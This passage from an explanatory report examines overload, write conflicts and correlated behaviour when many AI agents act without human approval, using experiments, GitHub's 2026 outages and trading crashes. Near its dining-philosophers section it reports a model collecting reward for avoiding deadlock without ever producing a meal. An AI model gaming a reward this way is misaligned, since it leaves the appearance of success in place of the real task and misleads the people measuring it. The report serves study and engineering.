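For the retailer, most of this is ordinary database engineering. An agent can ask the database to add $30 to a balance instead of setting the balance to $80. The database then reads, adds and writes within milliseconds, so changes made during the model's minute of reasoning aren't overwritten. Even the busiest record could then handle all the credits the fleet sends. To prevent the write skew, the agent can request a $50 refund on condition that the month's total stays within $100, and the database can check the condition and record the refund in one step.

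*S-Bus* offers some support for this view. Its tests compared the new server with PostgreSQL and Redis, two established data systems, while many agents wrote to the same items. Together, the systems rejected 427,308 conflicting writes, and none accepted a corrupt write. The paper claims that the new server is simpler to operate than ordinary databases, but not that it is faster.

Yang and colleagues argue that existing methods can't simply be carried over to agents. A lock that lasts milliseconds in a database may last minutes while a model reasons, and rejecting an attempt wastes expensive computation. A conventional program that restarts will also do the same thing given the same data, but an agent may not. They doubt that better models will remove the problem, because more agents still mean more conflicts, and negotiating in plain language is costly and hard to audit.

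Lyu and colleagues add that optimistic control assumes the system can keep changes private until it has checked them. An agent debugging a live cluster has to make a change and see the effect before it knows what to do next, so it can't keep its changes private. Undoing a cancelled agent's work is just as hard if the work has already affected the outside world.

These arguments are convincing for agents exploring a live system with a command line. They are much weaker for a refund desk, where a few fixed operations cover nearly everything and a developer can build the necessary checks into each one. Even CoAgent borrows most of its design from databases, including the fixed order and the reversing actions. The new part is that an agent whose work is out of date can tell how much of it to redo.

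Yang and colleagues also argue that many apparent failures of communication between agents are really conflicts over shared data. The *CooperBench* results suggest that this explanation has limits. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to agents that had heard their partner's plan in time but carried on as if the partner's work didn't exist. Running the agents in sequence might still have helped, since the second would have found the first one's finished code.

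### When is a conflict worth tolerating?

Preventing every conflict can slow agents down more than repairing some. Cursor eventually had a few agents plan the work and hundreds of others carry it out in their own copies of the code. One agent at first merged everything, but it became a bottleneck and the company removed it. Cursor also dropped a rule that every change had to be completely correct before an agent could submit it. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole system because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way.

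Without these controls, the system peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour. Agents sometimes edited the same file, and Lin says errors stayed at a low, steady rate because other agents soon fixed them. The approach still needs a final round of repairs before release. This is Cursor's own account, and it includes no figures for the error rate. The product was an experimental web browser that Cursor never meant outsiders to use.

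Yang and colleagues likewise accept weaker protection where agents' work barely overlaps, as when several agents each develop their own side of a debate. Whether the retailer can accept it depends on how many conflicts do real damage. If 1% of the fleet's 960 conflicts an hour do, and an employee needs ten minutes to fix each one, two people could keep up. If 10% do, it would take sixteen people.

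Employees can only repair the conflicts they know about. Broken code usually fails a test, but a lost update leaves a balance that looks normal. The retailer could catch these errors by having agents record every credit as a separate entry as well as updating the balance. A nightly program could then add up the entries and flag any customer whose balance doesn't match the total.

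## How does overload in one shared system spread to others?

A duplicate refund or a lost update usually harms one customer, but overload can spread to programs that have nothing to do with refunds. A program that waits on a slow system becomes slow itself, so the programs that call it have to wait too.

### A cascade, step by step

Suppose the retailer's agents send 6.7 requests a second to an internal refund service with 50 workers that each handle one request at a time. A request normally takes 0.3 seconds, so by Little's law only two workers are busy on average. Then a backup slows the customer database.

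1. Each request now takes ten seconds. The refund service would need 67 workers to keep up. Soon all 50 are waiting for the database, and the service can't answer even requests that don't need it.
2. The agents' software waits two seconds for each reply, then gives up.
3. It sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. If complaints keep arriving at the usual rate, the refund service now receives 20 requests a second.
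4. The extra requests fill the queue. By the time the service reaches one, nobody is waiting for the answer.
5. Every request, including a repeat, starts with a credential check at the company's login service, which can make 30 checks a second. The website and the warehouse need 12 of these. The agents used to need 6.7 and now need 20, so the login service falls behind.
6. The website and warehouse programs begin to time out, although their own databases are fine. They retry too, and their 12 checks a second become 36.

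With one approver, the same slow database causes no cascade. At 180 requests an hour, requests that take ten seconds each keep an average of half a worker busy, and even if every request is attempted three times, they add only 0.15 credential checks a second.

Full queues are especially harmful because the usual measurements can look healthy. The server completes requests as fast as ever, but the callers have all given up. Brooker (2021) describes such a system as having great throughput but no goodput, the rate of useful work.

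### How retries multiply

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. A refund request might pass from the agent to its tool library, then to a gateway, the refund service and the records service, which calls the database. If each of these five layers makes up to three attempts, one refund can cause 3⁵ = 243 database calls.

The layers together keep trying until one call succeeds or all 243 have failed. If each call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls per refund is (1 − p²⁴³)/(1 − p).

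| Share of database calls that fail | Average calls per refund |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 243 |

A trial with a healthy database would therefore show almost no extra load, however many layers are set to retry. Retries multiply the load only when the database is already failing and can least handle more calls.

An agent adds a layer of retries that conventional software doesn't have, because the model may decide to try again after the library underneath has used up its attempts. This layer has no limit unless a developer sets one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of agent programs for loops that might never end. Unlimited retries, tool calls and conversations between agents accounted for 47 of its findings, or 69%. One was in an assistant from NVIDIA's collection of example applications, where the loop ended only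 if the model returned the right kind of output. These findings show that developers do leave out the limit, although they are flaws in code and not recorded outages.

### Why can overload outlast its cause?

The retries alone sometimes keep the system overloaded even after the database speeds up again. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, after years of operating large systems. They call such failures outliers because nothing in a system's past points to them, and these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

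*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact account of metastable failure. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload. It is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but a temporary overload could cause lasting failure. The trigger is the event that starts the overload, and the sustaining effect is the feedback, such as retries, that keeps it going.

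Suppose a service can complete 100 requests a second. Callers wait two seconds for a reply and make up to three attempts, back to back. Normally, 80 new requests arrive each second and nearly all succeed right away. Then the service stalls for three seconds. When it resumes, 320 requests are waiting, some of them repeats. The service takes them in order, so a request that joins the queue now waits more than three seconds, but its caller stops waiting after two and tries again. Each new request is therefore sent three times, which raises the load to 240 a second. The queue grows by 140 a second, so no caller gets an answer in time even though the stall has ended.

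| New requests a second | Worst-case load | After a three-second stall | After a ten-second stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 240 | Stays overloaded | Stays overloaded |
| 40 | 120 | Recovers in about three seconds | Stays overloaded |
| 30 | 90 | Recovers in about two seconds | Recovers in about a minute |
| 5 | 15 | Recovers in a fraction of a second | Recovers in under two seconds |

The stable limit is the service's capacity divided by the most that retries can multiply the load. Here that is 100/3, or about 33 new requests a second. The service always recovers without help when the load is below this limit, but above it, recovery depends on how long the trigger lasts. Huang and colleagues note that no load is safe if callers can retry without limit.

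An operator can end the overload by reducing traffic only if new requests fall below 33 a second, even though the service handled 80 a second without trouble before the stall. After a minute of overload, about 8,800 requests are waiting. Clearing them would take roughly 15 minutes if new requests were cut to 30 a second, or about a minute and a half if they were cut to zero.

The retailer's records service can finish 10 requests a second, so with three attempts per request its stable limit is 3.3 a second, or 12,000 an hour. The fleet sends twice that. The service's utilisation, which seemed comfortable earlier at 67%, doesn't show whether it would recover from a stall. Supervised agents use only about 1.5% of the stable limit, so every stall during a trial would clear by itself, and the team might conclude that the service recovers well.

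Making each of the 200 agents wait for an answer before going on does little to prevent overload, because after a timeout, an abandoned request can stay in the queue while its agent sends another. If each agent makes three attempts in six seconds and then spends 30 seconds thinking before it tries again, together they send 16.7 requests a second to a service that can finish only ten.

### How the queue decides the outcome

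In the example, retries keep the service overloaded only because it works on requests that callers have already abandoned. If it answered 100 requests a second before the callers gave up, it would handle all 80 new ones and the retries would stop. Whether it can answer in time depends largely on how long the queue can get.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could finish 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients waited five seconds for a reply before retrying, up to five times. They raised the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server was still failing half an hour later when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

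A server that finishes 10 requests a second needs 15 seconds to work through a queue of 150. That is longer than the timeout, so every client gives up before its answer arrives. A queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds, so the server answers every request that gets into the queue in time. A longer queue lets the server refuse fewer requests, but it can keep the server busy answering clients that have already given up.

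Isaacs and colleagues reproduced the lasting failure with a simple test service on real cloud infrastructure. The share of traffic made up of retries was 20% higher there than in the simulation, and the team was still looking for the reason. The example has one server and one kind of request, but the researchers, several of them at AWS, say fairly simple models have been enough to study a range of failures in AWS's services.

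Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that looking at overload alone misses the cause. They say each component responds to trouble in a way that would help if it were alone but harms another component. For example, a client that gets no answer resends its request, which can help the client but lengthens the server's queue. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers swung repeatedly without lasting overload. A team that watches only for high load and slow responses could therefore miss some of these failures.

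### How often does this happen?

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and more than half required engineers to throttle or drop requests. Where the reports gave a duration, the outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours.

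About 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load, while about 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. A trigger can also overload a system by reducing its capacity while traffic stays the same. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second and sits behind a cache, a store of recent answers, that handles 90% of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can handle.

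These counts don't measure how likely a metastable failure is in any given system, because the researchers looked for severe incidents that companies had chosen to report. They marked some cases as only plausible because the reports were too vague. None of the cases involved AI agents. In one case, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of capacity recovered on its own from a large trigger, which supports the arithmetic above.

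### GitHub in 2026

GitHub is the best-documented case of agents putting pressure on a shared system. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time. In an April update, GitHub (2026) said the main driver was a rapid change in how people build software, and that agentic development workflows had accelerated sharply since the second half of December. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that monthly commits (saved changes to code) grew from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August. At that rate, commits would grow thirtyfold in about 19 months.

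Neither post separates agent traffic from human traffic, so the share due to agents is GitHub's judgment. The timing fits, and other explanations for a doubling in four months are hard to find. But the overall growth doesn't establish what caused any particular outage.

| Date in 2026 | What went wrong, by GitHub's account | Connection to agents |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Client programs and shorter caching overloaded an authentication database | Rapid growth in use, with no mention of agents |
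| April 23 | A regression made some merges undo earlier changes in 658 repositories | None, and no overload |
| April 27 | A search cluster became overloaded, probably because of a botnet | None claimed in a preliminary account |
| August 6 | A routine deployment reduced capacity in a nearly full service | Indirect, through growth |
| August 17 | Record traffic exceeded one data centre's limits, and a client bug multiplied retries | Indirect, through growth |
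| August 26 | A burst of events overwhelmed a database near its limit | Indirect, through growth |

The February outage shows how low traffic can hide a fault. According to GitHub, updated versions of two popular client programs had begun to send more than ten times as many reads, and the load grew as more users installed them. On Saturday, February 7, the company also shortened the life of cached user settings from 12 hours to 2. The system handled the weekend traffic, but on Monday the regular peak combined with the updated programs and the release of another AI model to overwhelm the database. The database also held login data, so every service that depended on it suffered.

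On August 6, failures began in GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests. GitHub's August availability report (2026) says a routine deployment reduced capacity at one site and pushed the others past their limit. The helper programs that carry traffic between services ran out of memory, and errors spread to caches, network addressing and other clusters. At the peak, 71% of jobs failed and 75% of the rest started more than five minutes late, according to International Business Times' *GitHub Down Now?*, which cites the incident record. A hidden bug then slowed recovery because the machines that run jobs kept retrying jobs that GitHub had already cancelled, so valid jobs had to wait.

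The August 17 outage followed the cascade almost step by step. Traffic in one data centre reached a new peak, and a helper program hit its limit on simultaneous requests. The helper didn't scale up because the automatic scaling policy monitored only the attached service, not the helper itself. Requests backed up until several load balancers, the machines that distribute traffic, ran out of room for connections. That slowed the shared authentication path, and then issues, pull requests, Actions and Copilot began to fail.

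A bug in client software sharply increased retries. Requests to the service that issues Copilot's access tokens rose from a normal 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000, according to the post-mortem quoted in ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. If the number of new requests had stayed the same, a limit of three attempts could at most have tripled the traffic. GitHub moved some traffic to Northern Virginia, but retries soon flooded that site as well. ITPro attributes the retry behaviour to the editor VS Code and says scraping attacks made the problem worse.

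Most services had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the token service took until 21:02 and recovered only after engineers reduced and blocked retries. An overload that outlasts its trigger by hours fits the description of a metastable failure, although GitHub doesn't use the term. The retry loop was an ordinary client bug, and nothing in GitHub's account suggests that an AI agent decided to send those requests.

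GitHub's chief technology officer called the outages of August 6 and 17 capacity failures and wrote that no code or configuration change had caused either. This is consistent with a faulty scaling policy, since the policy was presumably in place before the peak. It also means growth exposed an existing weakness, and a comparable rise in human traffic could have exposed it too.

On August 26, a burst of events arrived during the daily peak and overloaded a database that Actions depends on. Switching to a backup copy only partly helped. Engineers then throttled incoming work, but at first they let through slightly more than the database could handle, so they had to raise the limit slowly by hand. Nothing throttled the traffic automatically when the database first showed signs of strain.

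GitHub had five incidents in August. Oleksy's *GitHub availability report* (2026) for September counted two, and Oleksy's report for October counted eight. These counts alone give little information about how severe the incidents were or how many involved overload. In one incident on October 28, a problem at an outside provider of AI models made six of the models offered in Copilot less available at the same time, according to Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History*.

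### Do agents spread overload by replanning?

A conventional program that can't reach a service usually retries or stops, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task. If many agents switch to the same substitute service at once, they could overload it and spread the failure to systems that the original task never used.

Suppose the payment provider stops responding and half of the retailer's fleet switches to store credit. The store credit service now gets 3.3 requests a second. If it was built for one a second, it fails too. Agents may also read more records before they choose a new plan. If each makes five extra reads, the records service gets another 16.7 requests a second, but it can finish only ten a second. Engineers can trace the calls that a conventional program makes and plan for them, but an agent's choice of substitute is harder to predict.

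The effect may be smaller for two reasons. An agent that needs 30 seconds of reasoning before each new step sends requests more slowly than a software library that retries immediately. Switching also helps when the substitute has spare capacity. On August 27, more than half of Copilot requests for one model, Kimi K3, failed at the peak because of trouble at its provider. GitHub reported that requests on the automatic setting, which went to a different model, kept working. Switching is less useful when several alternatives have trouble at the same time, as happened on October 28.

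Nobody appears to have measured how much load agents move to other tools when they replan. Published tests mostly examine one agent at a time. In Gupta's tests, agents that reflected on their errors made more extra calls per fault, but that number doesn't show which systems received the calls. Liu and colleagues scored whether a retry was justified and how it affected the task, not how much traffic it caused. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examines how an agent's behaviour changes with the way an error reaches it, so the amount of replanning may depend partly on the software around the model.

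The claim that replanning worsens cascades is plausible but untested. The closest evidence is in *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers. It includes a simulation of 100 agents switching at the same moment to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If all 100 retry every second, they initially send 6,000 requests a minute, 400 times the limit. This shows that a substitute provider can be far too small for the load, but the simulation forces the agents to switch, so it doesn't show how often they would choose to. A test of the claim would need to disable one tool for a whole fleet and count the requests that reach every other tool.

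### Where can a safeguard break the cascade?

A circuit breaker is software on the caller's side that counts failed requests to a system and, after too many, stops sending requests for a while. It then lets a few through as a test and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. In the retailer's cascade, a breaker between the refund service and the database would return errors immediately, freeing the 50 workers for requests that don't need the database. If those errors go to the model, 200 agents may start looking for substitutes at once. The software that runs the agents could instead pause the affected tasks until the breaker resumes normal traffic.

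With backoff, a caller waits after a timeout before retrying, typically doubling the wait each time and adding some randomness so that callers don't all return together. In the worked example with 80 new requests a second, the three-second stall causes a little over 400 requests to time out. If callers spread their retries randomly over a minute, about seven extra requests arrive each second, which the service can absorb because it has room for 20. If every caller waits exactly a minute, the retries arrive in a five-second surge that causes more timeouts than the stall did.

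Backoff works best when disruptions are short. If the service stays down for an hour, backoff delays the retries, but three attempts per request still add up to 240 a second. Exponential backoff eliminated the failure in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, but late replies still counted in that model, so a longer pause gave the original answer time to arrive. A longer pause doesn't help in this way if the agent's software no longer accepts the original reply.

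A retry budget limits the multiplication by capping retries at a fraction of new requests, for example one retry for every ten. With 80 new requests a second, the load can't exceed 88, which is within the service's capacity, and the stable limit rises from 33 to about 91. If all five layers keep to such a budget, one refund causes at most 1.6 database calls on average, compared with 243 without one. However, some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt. After the August outages, GitHub began to apply consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts between its services. For a fleet, the budget must be enforced by software that all the agents share, because one agent can't tell how many retries the others are making.

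Load shedding protects the queue by refusing some requests quickly so that the server can finish the rest in time. In the worked example, the service can process 200 requests in the two seconds that callers wait, so it should refuse new ones before the queue reaches that length. Refusing requests also uses some of the server's capacity, so an overwhelmed server may need the systems in front of it to block traffic. On February 9, GitHub had to block traffic at a higher level but lacked switches precise enough to block only the requests it wanted to stop.

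A server can also give original requests priority over retries, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues found can eliminate the failure without the delays that backoff causes. To do this, the server has to recognise retries. If an agent rewords its request or makes up a new idempotency key, the retry looks like an original request, so it would also escape a retry budget that the server enforces. The retailer's software would solve both problems by deriving the key from the order.

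None of these measures helps the website and the warehouse if the login service fails for another reason. Giving each group of users separate capacity would keep the agents' credential checks from crowding out everyone else's. GitHub is making similar changes by isolating critical systems and removing their shared dependencies. In August it moved a group of authentication tables off its oldest shared database, which reduced the load on that database's copies by about a million queries a second.

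## When do many copies of one agent act like a single large actor?

Much of the arithmetic so far assumed that the retailer's agents act at random times, so that 24,000 writes an hour arrive at a fairly even 6.7 a second. But copies of one agent have the same model and instructions, and often the same schedule and trigger. Suppose a courier's report that a truck has broken down starts 200 agents, one for each customer with a parcel on board. Each agent spends about 30 seconds reading and reasoning, so the refunds might all go out within ten seconds of one another. The payment provider's token bucket would let about 150 through in that time and reject the rest.

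If four employees had to approve those refunds at 20 seconds each, the batch would take about 17 minutes, or longer if some of them were away. The provider would get one refund every five seconds. The employees would also decide differently, since one might prefer to send a replacement and another might phone the courier first. Spreading approval over several people and hours therefore staggers the refunds and varies the decisions. It wouldn't remove an error shared by all 200 proposals, but it would give the employees about 17 minutes to spot it.

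Many agents can also start at the same time when a job scheduled for midnight runs, a quota resets, the whole fleet receives new instructions, or an outage ends and synchronised retries arrive.

### How correlation raises the peak

Correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far two agents' loads move together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always act together. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive its effect on the total. If each of N agents has a load with variance σ², the variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

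Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 1,000 agents that each act in a given second with probability 0.01, so that σ² is 0.01 × 0.99.

| Correlation ρ | Average actions a second | Standard deviation | Average plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.4 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 105 |

At ρ = 0.1, the load varies as much as it would with ten independent actors that each send 100 requests at once. The standard deviation stays above three times the average no matter how large the fleet is, whereas with 10,000 independent agents it would be only 10% of the average.

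If the agents are independent, a service that can handle 20 requests a second falls short about once every 11 minutes, and only by a few requests. If they are correlated, the variance isn't enough to determine how much capacity the service needs, because the same correlation ρ can come from many small surges or a few enormous ones. Suppose the agents act independently in nine seconds out of ten, and in the tenth they all follow a shared signal that has a 1% chance of telling them to act. This also gives ρ = 0.1, but now all 1,000 requests arrive in the same second about once every 17 minutes. Because new requests keep arriving, the service that can handle 20 a second needs more than a minute and a half to clear the backlog. Even a service that can handle 105 a second needs nearly ten seconds, so callers with a two-second timeout will give up and retry.

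These effects are hard to see in a small trial. A correlation of ρ = 0.1 raises the standard deviation by only about 10% with three agents, but the same correlation raises it tenfold with 1,000.

Many copies of one agent can act like a single large actor if their probabilities of acting rise and fall together, for example by staying near zero most of the time and jumping towards one when a truck breaks down. The copies don't need to communicate, and each can make its own random choice.

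### Choosing between two servers

Copies can also crowd one resource while another sits unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and chose between two simulated servers. Server A could finish six jobs a round and server B two. In one test, the agents saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups running on GPT-6 Luna, every agent first chose A. The ten rejected agents then all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. When agents couldn't see the counts, those rejected mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

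In a harder test, nine agents had one round left. Server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. The agents also saw a record of a recent success at A. The two servers together had room for eight jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. Four of the five models sent nearly every valid request to A and finished about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9.

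Telling agents how many others were competing did not fix this for either of the two models tested this way. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, with or without the count. Giving each agent its own random number, without instructions for using it, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's total from 6.0 to 7.4 jobs and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4, but Luna and Haiku still chose A almost every time.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave all nine agents in a group the same number. Sol finished 5.1 jobs, compared with 7.25 when the numbers differed. The overall share of requests that went to A was nearly identical, so a team that tested the agents one at a time would see no difference between the two conditions.

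Crowding is harmless if the chosen server has room. The same unanimous choice did no harm when six jobs were waiting instead of nine, or when there was one more round to finish them.

### A warning that made congestion worse

Agents can also end up making the same choice because each tries to avoid the crowd. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two roads. The trip took 60 minutes if they split evenly and nearly 100 if almost all took the same road. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. Adding a sentence that warned that many drivers might switch to that road raised the average to 95. About 96% of the agents took the other road, though any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. All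 ten groups were still crowding onto one road after 100 rounds.

The effect varied by model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reasoning may have helped GPT-5.4 mini, which averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning with reasoning switched on. But it may not help every model, since GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

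Even the format of shared information can affect whether agents synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading the others' positions. Every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. The result was reversed for Claude agents in the stronger of two settings.

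### When everyone reaches for the same fork

Identical choices can also stop all work. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses an old computing puzzle in which philosophers sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, they are in deadlock and nobody can eat. The table shows how often groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash copies deadlocked or ran out of time, with 20 to 30 runs per condition.

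| Condition | Runs with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents act at once | 90% |
| Five agents act in turn | 0% |
| At once, after one round of messages | 87% |
| At once, after three rounds of messages | 0% |
| At once, with a prompt to think about what others will do | 5% |
| At once, with a rule on which fork to take first, by seat | 0% |
| Ten agents act at once | 10% |

When one approver accepts one action at a time, agents have to take turns. A supervised trial of Gemini could therefore have shown no deadlocks, while the same agents without approval would have deadlocked nine times in ten. But Claude Opus 4.5 agents deadlocked in 60% of runs even when they took turns, mostly because they kept waiting until time ran out, and in 55% when they acted at the same time. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of simultaneous runs, which is not clearly different from the 13% for random moves. All of these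 models date from 2025. Larger groups were also safer, because a full deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents.

A low deadlock rate can also be misleading. In a follow-up paper, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) found that a Mistral model averaged a reward of 0.827 without producing a single meal, because avoiding deadlock earned a bonus.

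Mori and Johnson had three or four agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a limited supply. With four agents and two units, groups of larger models requested too much in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%, compared with 31% if each agent had flipped a coin. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs differed in more than model size. They attribute the overload to correlated reasoning, but some of their data don't fit that explanation well. Groups told to be optimistic overloaded the supply in 89% of rounds because each agent asked nearly every time, yet their actions were almost uncorrelated from round to round. A shared bias like this raises the average load rather than its variance, so even a short trial would probably reveal it.

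### Do different models and random sampling prevent it?

Real fleets are more varied than these groups. The retailer's agents read different complaints, a company can mix models from several developers, and a model normally generates text partly at random. These differences should reduce correlation between agents.

An experiment with people provides some support for the value of variety. Ezaki and colleagues had 240 participants play the road game in groups of 20, and trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning, close to the result of choosing routes by coin flip. Some people habitually followed the warning and others habitually avoided it. Varying the message among agents also helped. When five of 20 agents got the warning and the rest got only travel times, trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none got the warning and 95 when all did.

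When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80. A company whose fleet behaves predictably could similarly lose out to anyone who notices the pattern.

Random sampling does little to vary the copies' choices if the model gives one option a 99% probability, because nearly all of them will still choose it. Mori and Johnson found that flipping an agent's final decision 15% of the time kept choices more varied than relying on random wording. Without any randomness, identical agents with identical information always make the same choice, and *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that they then miss the best result in a game that requires different choices. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents with identical descriptions and no randomness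 scored 0.7% on a coordination test, and labels as simple as "A0" and "A1" were enough to let them choose differently.

Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, is better evidence for well-calibrated randomness than against mixing models. In the experiment, seven agents running on small, old models competed for a limited resource. The simplest group consisted of coin flips with odds set to match the capacity, not copies of a model. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, a mixed group that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the coin flips did. When it could serve more than half, the mixed group almost never overloaded it. Among the groups that learned, identical agents did worse than mixed ones under scarcity.

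None of these experiments measured ρ in a working fleet. For the retailer, ρ is probably small on an ordinary day because each complaint is different, but it would rise when one event affects many customers. With 1,000 agents, even a ρ of 0.001 doubles the variance. Agents also converge when they share a single task, as the compiler agents did when they all fixed the same bug.

### What happened in automated trading?

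Financial markets have the best-documented failures of this kind, though the programs involved were much simpler than language models. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* recounts how the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes on May 6, 2010, and then recovered. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to a trader selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The trader used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same trader had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual orders and programs that also considered price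 and time.

High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The regulators found that in one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. The fall in futures stopped after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Each program followed its own rule, and the interaction between those rules caused the damage. How much the selling program contributed to the fall remains disputed, partly because US authorities later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that they said had also contributed.

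Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012, required no interaction between firms. According to the SEC's order, the brokerage's routing system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. That is about 1,500 trades a second. An employee approving one order every 20 seconds would have approved 135 in that time. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

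The cause was a faulty deployment. As Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy new code to one server, and nobody checked. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the servers where it worked, so those servers began to fail in the same way.

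A loop can also form between just two programs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a book on genetics. Each day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together they raised both prices by about 27% a day, and the higher one reached $23,698,655.93. Starting from $100, that climb would take 52 days, or less than a minute if the programs updated once a second. Neither rule keeps raising the price if the other seller's price stays fixed, so neither program would have shown a problem if tested alone.

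In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from many countries, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring such risks. These warnings concern a possible crash, not one that AI agents have already caused. A wider choice of models would reduce the danger of firms acting alike, but it wouldn't rule out a flash crash like the one in 2010, when the trading programs belonged to different firms and followed different strategies.

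## How can a load test find these failures before approval is removed?

A load test applies a chosen volume of work to a system to see where and how it fails. The retailer can run one on a copy of its systems while employees still approve every real refund.

### Can the agents cope, or can everything they touch?

Much of the advice on load testing agents concerns how many users an agent service can handle at once. *How to load test voice agents and get meaningful results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tool from LiveKit, which hosts voice agents. The tool opens virtual rooms and puts an agent in each, along with a dummy participant that plays the agent's own speech back to it. The operator then checks how long agents take to join and reply, whether their greetings arrive, and how many connections fail.

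The retailer could pass this test with 1,000 rooms and never send a refund, because the test uses an echo in place of a customer complaining about a late parcel. It wouldn't show whether the payment provider accepts 6.7 refunds a second or whether two agents can update one customer's balance correctly. A service that passes could even make those problems worse, because running more agents sends more work to the database behind them.

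Salesforce's *Scale or Fail?*, a checklist for testing agents and other software, recommends testing whole workflows in a full copy of a company's system and setting the load in requests per second instead of a number of users. This suits agents, because one user's task may cause two writes or fifty. But its examples of pass criteria are a page that loads within two seconds and an error rate of at most 0.5%. A lost update meets both criteria, and so does a duplicate refund, which the company's software counts as two fast successes. To find these failures, the retailer has to check its records after the test as well as the responses during it.

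### What arithmetic can find first

Before testing, the retailer should list every system its agents depend on, with each system's limit and its other users. It can then compare the limits with the load it expects once agents act without approval. The table makes this comparison using limits from the earlier examples. The load is calculated as if every write made one request to each system, which overstates the number of refunds if half of the writes only correct records.

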